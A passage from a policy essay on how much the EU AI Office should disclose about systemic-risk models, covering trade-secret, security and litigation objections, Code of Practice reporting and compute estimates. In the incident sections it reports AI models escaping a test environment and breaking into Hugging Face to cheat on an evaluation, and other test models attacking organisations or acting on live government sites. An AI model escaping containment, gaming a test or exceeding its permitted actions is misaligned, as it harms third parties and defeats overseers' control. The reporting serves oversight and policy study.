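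Industry groups defended the choice when the AI Office consulted on the Code of Practice in 2024. SIIA, an association of nearly 400 software and information companies, supported model cards but warned that rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. In its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation 'Future-Proof AI Act'* (2024), ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, thought that details of training and evaluation helped downstream providers, but that giving them to the general public would not improve accountability or trust. It added that most people have little use for training data. That is surely true, but most people don't read company accounts either, and they still benefit when analysts and journalists do. ITIF was also objecting to the release of much more detail than a list of models would contain.

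### What rivals could learn

The competition argument is most convincing when companies point to particular methods. The joint paper named how a model's architecture departs from standard practice, as well as information about "each step or stage" of training. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft added the methods and models used to generate synthetic data. A design change may come out of months of failed experiments, and a competitor could learn of it from one paragraph. Microsoft suggested that firms instead describe how their architectural choices affect the model's behaviour, which would help a regulator assess risk without explaining how to copy the design.

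The joint paper also classed parameter counts as trade secrets, and Microsoft wrote in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that training compute "could be highly sensitive information". Microsoft didn't explain why, but presumably the worry is that a rival could use the figure to estimate the cost of a training run and, with a few other figures, work out part of how the model was made.

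The explanation that accompanies the compute figure in a notification may reveal more than the figure, because it may give the number of chips and how long they ran, or the number of parameters and training examples. This is a good reason not to publish notifications as filed, but a much weaker reason to withhold a list entry, which needs neither the explanation nor anything about architecture or synthetic data.

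Two of the companies' submissions make a broad compute band easier to defend. Google, in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, and the joint paper's signatories both asked for bands or categories instead of exact parameter counts. They were discussing what to report under the Code, so they did not agree to public bands, but they evidently considered a band less sensitive than a count. Microsoft pointed out that the draft Code would give a model's training compute only to authorities, and not to the firms that modify the model. A public band would give those firms an approximate figure.

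Unreleased models are a harder problem because a provider may have to notify the Commission before training begins. Rivals could then learn from a prompt listing that a large model was coming, months before its launch, and might bring forward their own releases or try to hire the team. If every provider on the list disclosed the same facts, some of the harm would cancel out, but a developer that stayed out of the EU market could read about its competitors without being listed itself. Most of this harm ends when the model is released, so it justifies delaying the listing but not permanently omitting the model.

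Rivals could also obtain secrets through enforcement. CCIA Europe raised this concern in April 2026 in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings*, its response to the Commission's draft rules for evaluating models and fining providers. CCIA Europe represents large, mainly American technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. A company facing a fine has a right to see the Commission's file, and CCIA Europe feared that the file might contain another firm's source code or trade secrets. It wanted outsiders to see such material only if they needed to, and objected to the Commission's broad discretion over redactions. It also warned that one independent expert might evaluate several competing providers and accidentally pass secrets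 between them.

These are plausible routes for a leak because there are so few companies and qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, addresses the first route fairly well. The accused company receives redacted documents, while a limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the full file on condition that they don't share it with their client. If one of these advisers takes a job with that company or another in the same market within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the material.

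CCIA Europe got less of what it wanted on experts. The regulation does not bar an expert from evaluating several rival providers, though the Commission must consider the expert's earlier appointments and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Providers may comment on an expert's suitability but cannot veto the appointment. CCIA Europe had also called the one-week period for objecting to the disclosure of information a firm considers confidential particularly short, but the Commission kept it. A firm that objects in time gets at least another week if the Commission decides to go ahead with disclosure.

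### Thieves, attackers and the regulator's own files

The security argument is strongest for a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls and retrain it for other purposes. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, cited a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways of attacking them. BSA argued that compulsory access to weights would contradict regulators' own demands that they be closely guarded, and would encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security or hostile aims. It proposed controlled access through an interface, joint testing or secure computing environments, which would all leave the weights with the developer.

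Both associations also opposed a power to make providers switch off the logs that record what the Commission does with a model. CCIA Europe said this could conflict with the provider's own duty to protect the model against cyberattack. BSA said that a provider without logs could not check whether the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. The objection is reasonable, since companies also use logs to detect intruders using someone else's credentials. But a provider that can watch an evaluation learns which questions the evaluators ask, and could prepare its next model for them.

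The European Commission accepted little of this. Its final regulation allows it to request weights, source code and every level of access that the provider's employees have, if that access is appropriate to the evaluation. BSA's request to drop source code was unlikely to succeed because Article 92(3) of the AI Act already mentions source code. The Commission may still require a provider to disable logging, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

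The Commission also has to keep the information secure after receiving it. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, the EU body that assesses new drugs, disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had obtained documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, some of which appeared online the following month. The AI Office could become a similar target because it would hold documents from several competing developers. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers include evaluating models before release, so some of the documents may concern models not yet on sale. CCIA Europe asked for firm cybersecurity rules for both officials and outside experts. The final regulation applies Article 78's security requirements to the experts and makes them commit to security protocols, but the Commission only has to "take into account and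 assess" the protection an expert already has.

All this supports collecting less information and guarding it better. It has little to do with publishing a fact that is harmless in itself, since an attacker gains nothing by stealing from the AI Office what is already on a public list. Companies have, however, extended the security argument to descriptions of models. The joint paper's signatories objected to giving the locations of data centres or saying where they store weights, which could plainly help a thief or saboteur. A notification of training compute need not include either.

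Google claimed more broadly that detailed parameter counts and disclosures about training infrastructure and energy use "would create security vulnerabilities", but did not say how. Details of the infrastructure might help an attacker plan, but a thief could learn little more from a parameter count than how large a file to look for, and even less from a compute band. A list could do some harm by drawing attention to a little-known developer with poor defences whose model had just entered the class. That developer would already have a legal duty to secure the model, and the Commission could check its defences before publishing the entry. An official listing would hardly make the best-known companies more attractive to thieves.

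OpenAI's safety concern in 2023 was that a full account of how to train a powerful model could help someone else build one without safeguards, even if nobody stole anything. This is a serious reason to keep training methods confidential. It applies to the technical material a provider might send when contesting classification, but hardly at all to the fact that its model is in the systemic-risk class.

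### Lawsuits over training data

Companies rarely list litigation among their reasons for secrecy, but their comments on copyright suggest that it worries them. Google complained that the draft Code's rules on opt-outs and purchased datasets would create "substantial liability risk". The joint paper's signatories objected to having to show that they had complied with copyright law. They argued that whoever alleges infringement normally has to substantiate it, and that the draft reversed this burden. Microsoft made the same objection in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*.

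Developers have reason to worry about the cost of lawsuits. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a US class action by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. How a developer obtained its data can matter as much in court as what the data contained. A detailed public account of that data would let rights holders identify possible claims much more cheaply, and even a developer that expected to win would have to pay lawyers in several countries.

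Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret. Avoiding a justified legal claim is a different kind of benefit, so fear of lawsuits does not by itself make a fact a trade secret. A licensing price or an unusual way of filtering web pages might qualify because competitors would want it. The fact that a firm used a pirated library is harder to defend as a trade secret, since outsiders would mainly use it as evidence. The same dataset can involve both kinds of information, so a company can have a good claim to secrecy for only part of a document describing it.

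Companies may find it easy to label information a trade secret. An Oxford Law Blogs post (2025) argued that Article 78 lets companies claim trade secrecy with little evidence, and that asserting confidentiality is often enough to obstruct access. The July 2026 regulation partly answers this criticism, but only for proceedings that may lead to a fine, not for ordinary notifications. In such proceedings, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify its claim for each document, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the company fails to do so.

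The litigation argument has little bearing on the list itself, because nobody has proposed that an entry describe training data, and rights holders looking for evidence would start with the public training-content summaries. The argument becomes relevant if a provider contests its classification and sends the Commission details of how it selected and processed its data. Publishing those details in full could give the provider's opponents material for a lawsuit, but a one-line note that the Commission had accepted or rejected the provider's arguments would not.

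### Would firms tell the regulator less?

Confidentiality may encourage companies to be candid. Model providers made this argument most directly about outside evaluators. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, they asked that external assessors not be able to publish their results, because publication "could disincentivize necessary cooperation". The same reasoning applies to regulators, since a company that expects its answers to appear in the press will probably have its lawyers write them and be less candid.

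Notification leaves less room for this than voluntary testing does. A provider must report its compute whether or not it trusts the AI Office, and risks a fine if it doesn't. It can still be unhelpful within the rules, for example by giving a figure just inside the 30% margin and a very brief account of its method. The threat of a fine gets the Commission an answer, but doesn't necessarily give it access to the engineer who knows what was left out.

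Candour matters more for the extra technical information that the Commission recommends, but does not require, from providers that contest classification. These providers have a reason to be open, because they bear the burden of proof. But a provider that expected the Commission to publish the material might accept the classification to keep its secrets, and the Commission would learn less about a borderline model. Keeping the supporting evidence confidential therefore helps the Commission regulate, though it would be hard to say the same of keeping the outcome secret.

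The dispute over the Code also suggests that confidentiality alone does not make companies forthcoming. The AI Act already protected documentation sent to the AI Office, yet the joint paper's signatories proposed replacing descriptions of tests and their results with "a general statement" about any testing. They may have doubted that the protection would hold, and some of the documentation in the draft was meant for downstream providers. But they also complained about the workload, which confidentiality would not reduce.

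Aviation offers the best-known evidence that people report more when they feel safe. In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near-accidents and mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which had no such power, took over the collection in 1976. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

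Confidentiality alone probably doesn't explain this success, because reporters are also protected from penalties and deal with a body separate from the one that enforces the rules. The AI Office both receives the information and enforces the law. Removing names also wouldn't work well with only a handful of providers, since a description of an advanced model would often identify its developer. NASA also publishes many of the reports in a public database, which describes what happened without naming who made the mistake. The Article 52(6) list, by contrast, would name the model and could omit nearly everything else.

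A closer parallel comes from American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up an institute to study safety problems at its plants. The institute gave its reports to the nuclear regulator on condition that they stayed confidential, and a campaign group sued to obtain them. In 1992, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the regulator. It held that information a company supplies voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally make it public, partly because companies could stop supplying it if it were published. The court kept a stricter test for the confidentiality of information that the government compels companies to supply, but accepted that publicity might make even that information less reliable.

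The ruling has no authority in the EU, and it rests on judges' reasoning about incentives, not on a measurement of candour. But its distinction between compulsory and voluntary disclosure fits the AI Act well. The compute report and the fact of classification are on the compulsory side, so making them public is less likely to stop developers from providing information. The extra evidence and the private "compliance dialogues" are mostly voluntary. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". The AI Office's promise of confidentiality may explain only part of that cooperation, since the Office could not yet impose fines.

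The Commission's rules now give firms some reason to be careful about what they volunteer. Under Article 9(2) of the July 2026 regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings that may lead to a fine agrees that the accused company may have access to them, subject to the restrictions on confidential material. This does not apply to an ordinary notification, but a provider would have to consider it before helping with an investigation into a rival. By December 2026 the AI Office had also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, so it no longer depends entirely on what developers choose to tell it.

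## The case for telling regulators everything and the public a summary

Most of the developers' objections are to publication. They apply less to sharing information with officials who have a legal duty of confidentiality, or with outside experts who have accepted the same duty. Some people therefore want companies to tell regulators nearly everything, let selected experts see what they need, and give everyone else a summary. The EU's rules for systemic-risk models mostly work this way.

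Defenders of this arrangement have different motives. OpenAI leaned this way in 2023 when it planned to share GPT-4's details with selected third parties, as did ITIF in its view of what downstream providers need. Safety groups care more about the regulator's role. In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for instance about compute and evaluation results.

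Verification is probably the best reason for this middle view. If a company published its training compute, most readers would have to take the figure on trust, but an official who can demand the hardware records can check it. Some information is also dangerous to publish. If a developer tests whether its model helps with biological weapons, a public summary can give the result without the method. A full account would show an evaluator how thorough the test was, but it might also show an attacker which approaches worked.

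The EU has long treated new medicines in much the same way. A drug company submits its full dossier to the European Medicines Agency, whose experts assess it. The agency then writes an assessment report and publishes it with commercially confidential information removed. Under the Code of Practice, however, the developer writes the public summary, so readers get the company's view of its model rather than the AI Office's.

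### Who sees what under the Code of Practice

The Code's Transparency chapter centres on a Model Documentation Form. A provider fills it in before placing a model on the EU market, keeps it up to date and stores it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Marks beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

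The division broadly follows two annexes to the AI Act. Annex XII lists what a company building on the model should receive, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, size, licence, inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Annex XI, which lists what authorities may see, includes most of the same items and adds the main design choices and the reasons for them, the number of training examples, the training time, the compute and the energy use.

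Downstream providers should receive their part of the documentation form within 14 days of asking, unless the model's provider has a legitimate reason for delay. The AI Office sees the form only if it asks for it, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The Code encourages model providers to publish the documentation but does not require them to.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also send the AI Office two documents unprompted. One of them, the Safety and Security Framework, sets out the company's standing rules for managing systemic risk. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, describes the precautions for each, estimates when future models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and names who in the company is responsible. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.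 It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The Model Report applies those rules to a particular model and is due by the time of release, again without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what circumstances would undermine that conclusion. It also describes its tests, with five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection is sensible because a company might otherwise choose flattering examples.

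The report must also outline the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months. Few facts would interest a competitor more, and companies seem very unlikely to agree to disclose these plans to anyone but a regulator. A company acting in good faith can have up to 15 more days to finish the full report if it sends an interim one. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

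| Information | AI Office | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, architecture, size, licence, inputs and outputs | On request | On request | If the provider chooses |
| Type and origin of training data | On request | On request | Training-content summary |
| Design choices, compute, training time, energy use | On request | No general right | If the provider chooses |
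| Safety and Security Framework | Full copy, automatically | No general right | Summary, under conditions |
| Model Report | Full copy, automatically | No general right | Summary, under conditions |
| Serious-incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No general right | No duty to publish |

Companies must also give enough independent evaluators free access to a model's most advanced versions, including variants with minimal safety restrictions, to help monitor it after release. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow responsible disclosure rules. These evaluators may publish their findings, even though model providers asked in early 2025 for outside assessors to be barred from publishing. Publication normally comes within 30 business days, though a serious risk can justify a longer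 delay.

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "where necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". In practice the company first decides whether a summary is necessary, although the AI Office can challenge that decision. A summary must outline the results of the risk assessment and describe the safeguards. It must leave out anything that would make a safeguard less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information.

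Even where publication might be necessary, a company need not publish a summary of the report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The reference can be a model released before the Code appeared in July 2025, or a later one whose full risk assessment found the risks acceptable and whose report the AI Office has received. This exemption will seldom cover a company's most capable new model, but it could well cover a smaller version released a few months later. If all of a company's models qualify, the company need not publish a summary of its framework either.

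The first condition is not essential, as California's SB 53 shows. That law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, with redactions for trade secrets and security, whether or not publication would reduce a risk. Companies covered by both laws therefore have to publish a good deal that they could argue against publishing under the EU Code.

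### Access to the model itself

A Model Report is still the company's own account, but the European Commission can check it by evaluating the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Articles 2 to 4 of the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 govern those evaluations.

Under Article 2, the Commission must adopt a decision specifying the technical means of access, the components it wants to examine, the conditions and the time limit. For some questions, an application programming interface (API), through which a tester sends prompts and receives answers, may be enough. But an evaluator who sees only a refusal cannot easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has learned not to show it. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and test it again. The power to request weights and source code is therefore important, and the Commission can also ask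 for access to the hosting infrastructure and to the state of the system while it runs.

The Commission may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, because an evaluation may need thousands of runs and a provider could obstruct it by offering a slow connection. More generally, providers may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an evaluation. The Commission can also make them disable logging, which keeps its own methods confidential too.

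Few officials could run all these tests themselves, but Articles 3 and 4 let the Commission appoint independent experts. It can select them through an open call, keep a standing list for later evaluations, hire them under the EU's procurement rules, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The experts must declare any interests and remain independent throughout. They owe the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials under Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty.

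The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information. A provider can have an expert dismissed only by proving "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria, which makes it hard for companies to remove a demanding evaluator.

These three articles do not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. An expert working for the Commission may therefore have access to much more information than an evaluator chosen by the company under the Code, but much less freedom to disclose it.

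### The first information requests

The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, asking for documents and explanations rather than access to models. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. A company that ignores such a request is not fined immediately. The Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it still doesn't answer, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explained.

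Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they protected their models and physical infrastructure, and in particular how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave external evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, including developers that had not published a training-content summary or had ignored earlier informal questions.

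Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. A week later, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the recipients and noted that the Commission had not published a full list. The article gave no source for the three names, so they are plausible but unconfirmed.

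The Commission was more open about a later set of requests, which concerned security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent them after deciding that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

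By early December the Commission was assessing "the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic", a spokesperson told Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission had thus confirmed the names of two recipients and the subject of its questions while still considering an investigation. It would need a specific reason to treat the names of the August recipients as more sensitive. Perhaps a company might appear to be under suspicion when it had only received routine questions.

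### What the AI Office knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The most serious of those incidents tested whether the regulator hears everything. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), they did so to cheat on the test and stole no customer data. Hugging Face had already described the attack publicly, and its co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported. OpenAI then disclosed that its models were responsible.

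Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. But on 31 July a Commission official told reporters in Brussels that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had attacked three organisations during tests, had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, as *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reported. It is unclear from the official's statement whether they did so weeks or hours beforehand.

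Both accounts can be true. If the AI Office knew and Benifei did not, confidential reporting worked roughly as its defenders intend, and his complaint is about how the system was designed. The legislators who wrote the law had no more access to the report than the public did. A short public notice that the AI Office had received an incident report, without technical details, would have addressed his complaint with little harm to OpenAI, which was about to publish anyway.

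The public eventually learned much more, but not from the Commission. Delangue had asked OpenAI on 25 July to release details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a fuller report on 26 August, and METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, published an investigation with the same date. Before then, Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* fairly complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible. An expert organisation that can investigate and publish can inform the public in a way that a confidential report to the AI Office cannot.

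Later cases showed that the regulator may not always receive a report. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents without undue delay but is not entirely clear about how serious they must be. The Code sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for disruption of critical infrastructure, but these help only once a company accepts that the incident qualifies.

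OpenAI filed a report that month about a hijacked German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that nobody had explained which obligation the report was filed under, and that no measurable harm had come to light. None of the Code's deadlines fits well when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no definite damage.

There is a wider gap for models still under development. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so it is unclear how the Act applies to a model that escapes a test (MLex, 2026). OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already on sale in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and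 Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the next incident involves only an unreleased model, the AI Office may have to rely on the developer to report it voluntarily.

### Pre-release access in the United States

The United States also has a form of confidential access. In June 2026, President Trump ordered pre-release federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days in advance. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to DW. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the arrangement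 amounts to licensing in practice.

The public knows little about how the American testing framework works. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it. This is more secretive than the European system, where the Commission's files are closed but anyone can read the rules on what it may demand from a company and whom it may appoint to test a model. A lawyer can therefore argue that a European official has exceeded Article 2 of the implementing regulation. Such an argument is much harder to make against an American official, because nobody outside the process has seen the terms.

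The American system has one practical advantage in letting officials examine a model before the public gets it. Under the EU Code, the full Model Report may arrive on the day of release, or up to 15 days later with an extension. The Commission can act earlier, and in urgent cases can order interim measures that keep a model off the market, but only if it knows enough about the model to find an apparent breach of the law.

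American incident reporting is still taking shape. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and assigned a senior defence official to design a process for reporting them to the federal government. Hoefer thinks AI harms would be easier to deal with if everyone worked from a shared factual record. If only federal officials received the reports, only the government would have that record. Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

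### Who checks the regulator

The main objection to the middle view is that the public cannot check a regulator whose file it cannot see. If the AI Office accepted a weak Model Report, outsiders could not tell whether it had good technical reasons, too few staff, or a wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Staffing is a real concern. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work. Without the Article 52(6) list, outsiders also can't count the models for which a report should exist.

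Defenders of the system can point first to the courts. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction to review fines under the AI Act, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. But the company concerned is the party most likely to sue, and it is unlikely to complain that the Commission was too lenient. A downstream provider has a small role. If its complaint led to formal proceedings that may end in a fine, the Commission must hear its views before closing them. Other people can request documents under the EU's access law and go to court if the Commission refuses, though they will face the law's exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

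Parliament can put questions to commissioners and call them to hearings. Benifei's experience suggests that this works better after an incident has become public than before. Members could do more if they could read sensitive documents under supervision, as they read draft texts in a secure room during the EU's trade negotiations with the United States. A similar arrangement for a few members of the responsible committees would let elected politicians check the AI Office without publishing anyone's trade secrets, though those members still could not tell voters exactly what they had seen.

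The scientific panel has expertise that most politicians lack. Besides sending qualified alerts, it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. However, the Commission chooses the panel's members, who are also bound by confidentiality. The panel is a good safeguard against officials misunderstanding a technical report, but it is less effective when they understand the report and do nothing.

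The AI Act's Advisory Forum brings in more outsiders, including civil-society groups and companies. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as one of two co-chairs and heard from the AI Office about its enforcement work. The Forum must publish an annual report on its activities, and could use it to tell the public how many evaluations the AI Office had begun and finished, if the Office gave it the numbers.

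Whistleblowers may be the most useful check, because they can know that a company has misled the regulator. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for them, and under the Code companies must tell staff every year about their whistleblowing policy. A report to the AI Office helps to control the company, but not the AI Office itself. The EU's Whistleblower Directive helps with that by generally protecting people who go public after reporting a breach to the authorities, if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. It is less clear how much the directive protects an engineer employed in San Francisco, where many potential whistleblowers are likely to work.

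## What a public listing would reveal about a model

Outsiders can check the AI Office's work only against what it publishes, but developers object to publishing more, mainly because rivals would benefit. How much a rival could learn from the Article 52(6) list depends on the detail in each entry and on whether the entry appears before or after the model's release. The Commission could list only a model's name, add its training compute, or also add the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

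### The name alone

Listing a model that is already on sale would reveal only that it is classified as having systemic risk. If it was classified because it passed the compute threshold, a rival could conclude that its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but could not tell whether it took 1.1 × 10²⁵ or fifty times that.

A listing would reveal less about a model as more models qualify. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, each entry would reveal more, but the list would cover fewer companies, mostly those whose spending on data centres is hardest to hide.

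A company might suffer more from being left off the list than from being on it. If it advertises its model as equal to the best, customers who notice that the model is not listed may decide that the advertising is false. But the company might have trained an equally good model with less compute, or the model might be old enough to have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could prevent some of this confusion with a note at the top of the list.

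The European Commission publicly names products under the Digital Services Act. In a press release of 31 August, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026), it announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. OpenAI already has a product on one public list of services under stricter EU rules, so it is hard to see what more a competitor would gain from finding one of OpenAI's released models on another. The comparison doesn't extend to unreleased models, because a service needs millions of users before it can be designated.

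### From parameters and data to compute

Adding a compute figure makes the entry more useful to a rival, but how useful depends on how compute relates to a model's design. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token takes this form:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission gives the same formula in its guidelines, with P in place of N, and limits it to "some dense large language models". The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

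For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose figures are public, the calculation is:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Anyone with the two inputs can do this calculation in a minute. A rival reading the list would have only the result.

### Working backwards from compute

From compute alone, the rival cannot work out both the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, because a small model trained on a lot of text can take exactly as much compute as a large model trained on less. To estimate them, the rival must assume a ratio between the two. A common choice is 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 to be roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of training compute.

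If a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter (D = 20N), then compute C is about 120N², and N is about √(C/120). For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. The parameter estimate is almost 40% too high and the token estimate almost 30% too low, because Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter, not 20.

Other models give much worse results, as the table shows. The last row is an example from the annex to the Commission's guidelines, which does not name the model.

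| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Actual parameters and tokens | Estimate at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 405 billion; 15.6 trillion | 560 billion; 11 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 70 billion; 15 trillion | 230 billion; 4.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 671 billion, of which 37 billion active per token; 14.8 trillion | 170 billion; 3.3 trillion |
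| Commission's "Model C" | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.6 billion; 36 trillion | 33 billion; 0.7 trillion |

Model C was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, so the estimate is about 55 times its actual size. Developers often train small models for far longer than the 2022 ratio suggests, because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. The 30% margin that the Commission allows in reported compute matters much less, because the estimated number of parameters depends on the square root of compute and so shifts by only about 15%.

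A well-equipped rival could use its own experiments instead of the 2022 ratio, however. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes training many small models and extrapolating from them. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the results pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta built. A competitor with similar experimental results could have made nearly the same estimate from the compute figure alone. It would still have had to guess that Meta had followed its own results and not chosen a smaller, cheaper model.

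The parameter count is harder to guess for sparse models. In a "mixture of experts", the network has many specialised parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Compute then depends on the number of active parameters, which has no fixed relation to the total. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimate of 170 billion is wrong for both, at more than four times the active number and about a quarter of the total.

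Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, makes it harder to infer a model's size from its total training compute. It can take a large share of that total. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described its reinforcement learning as running "at pretraining scale". The cumulative figure in a notification combines this stage with pre-training. If half of a reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP went on reinforcement learning, a rival who assumed it was all pre-training would overestimate the model's size by about 40%, even with the right ratio of training tokens to parameters. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning also goes on generating attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for pre-training.

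### What compute reveals about cost

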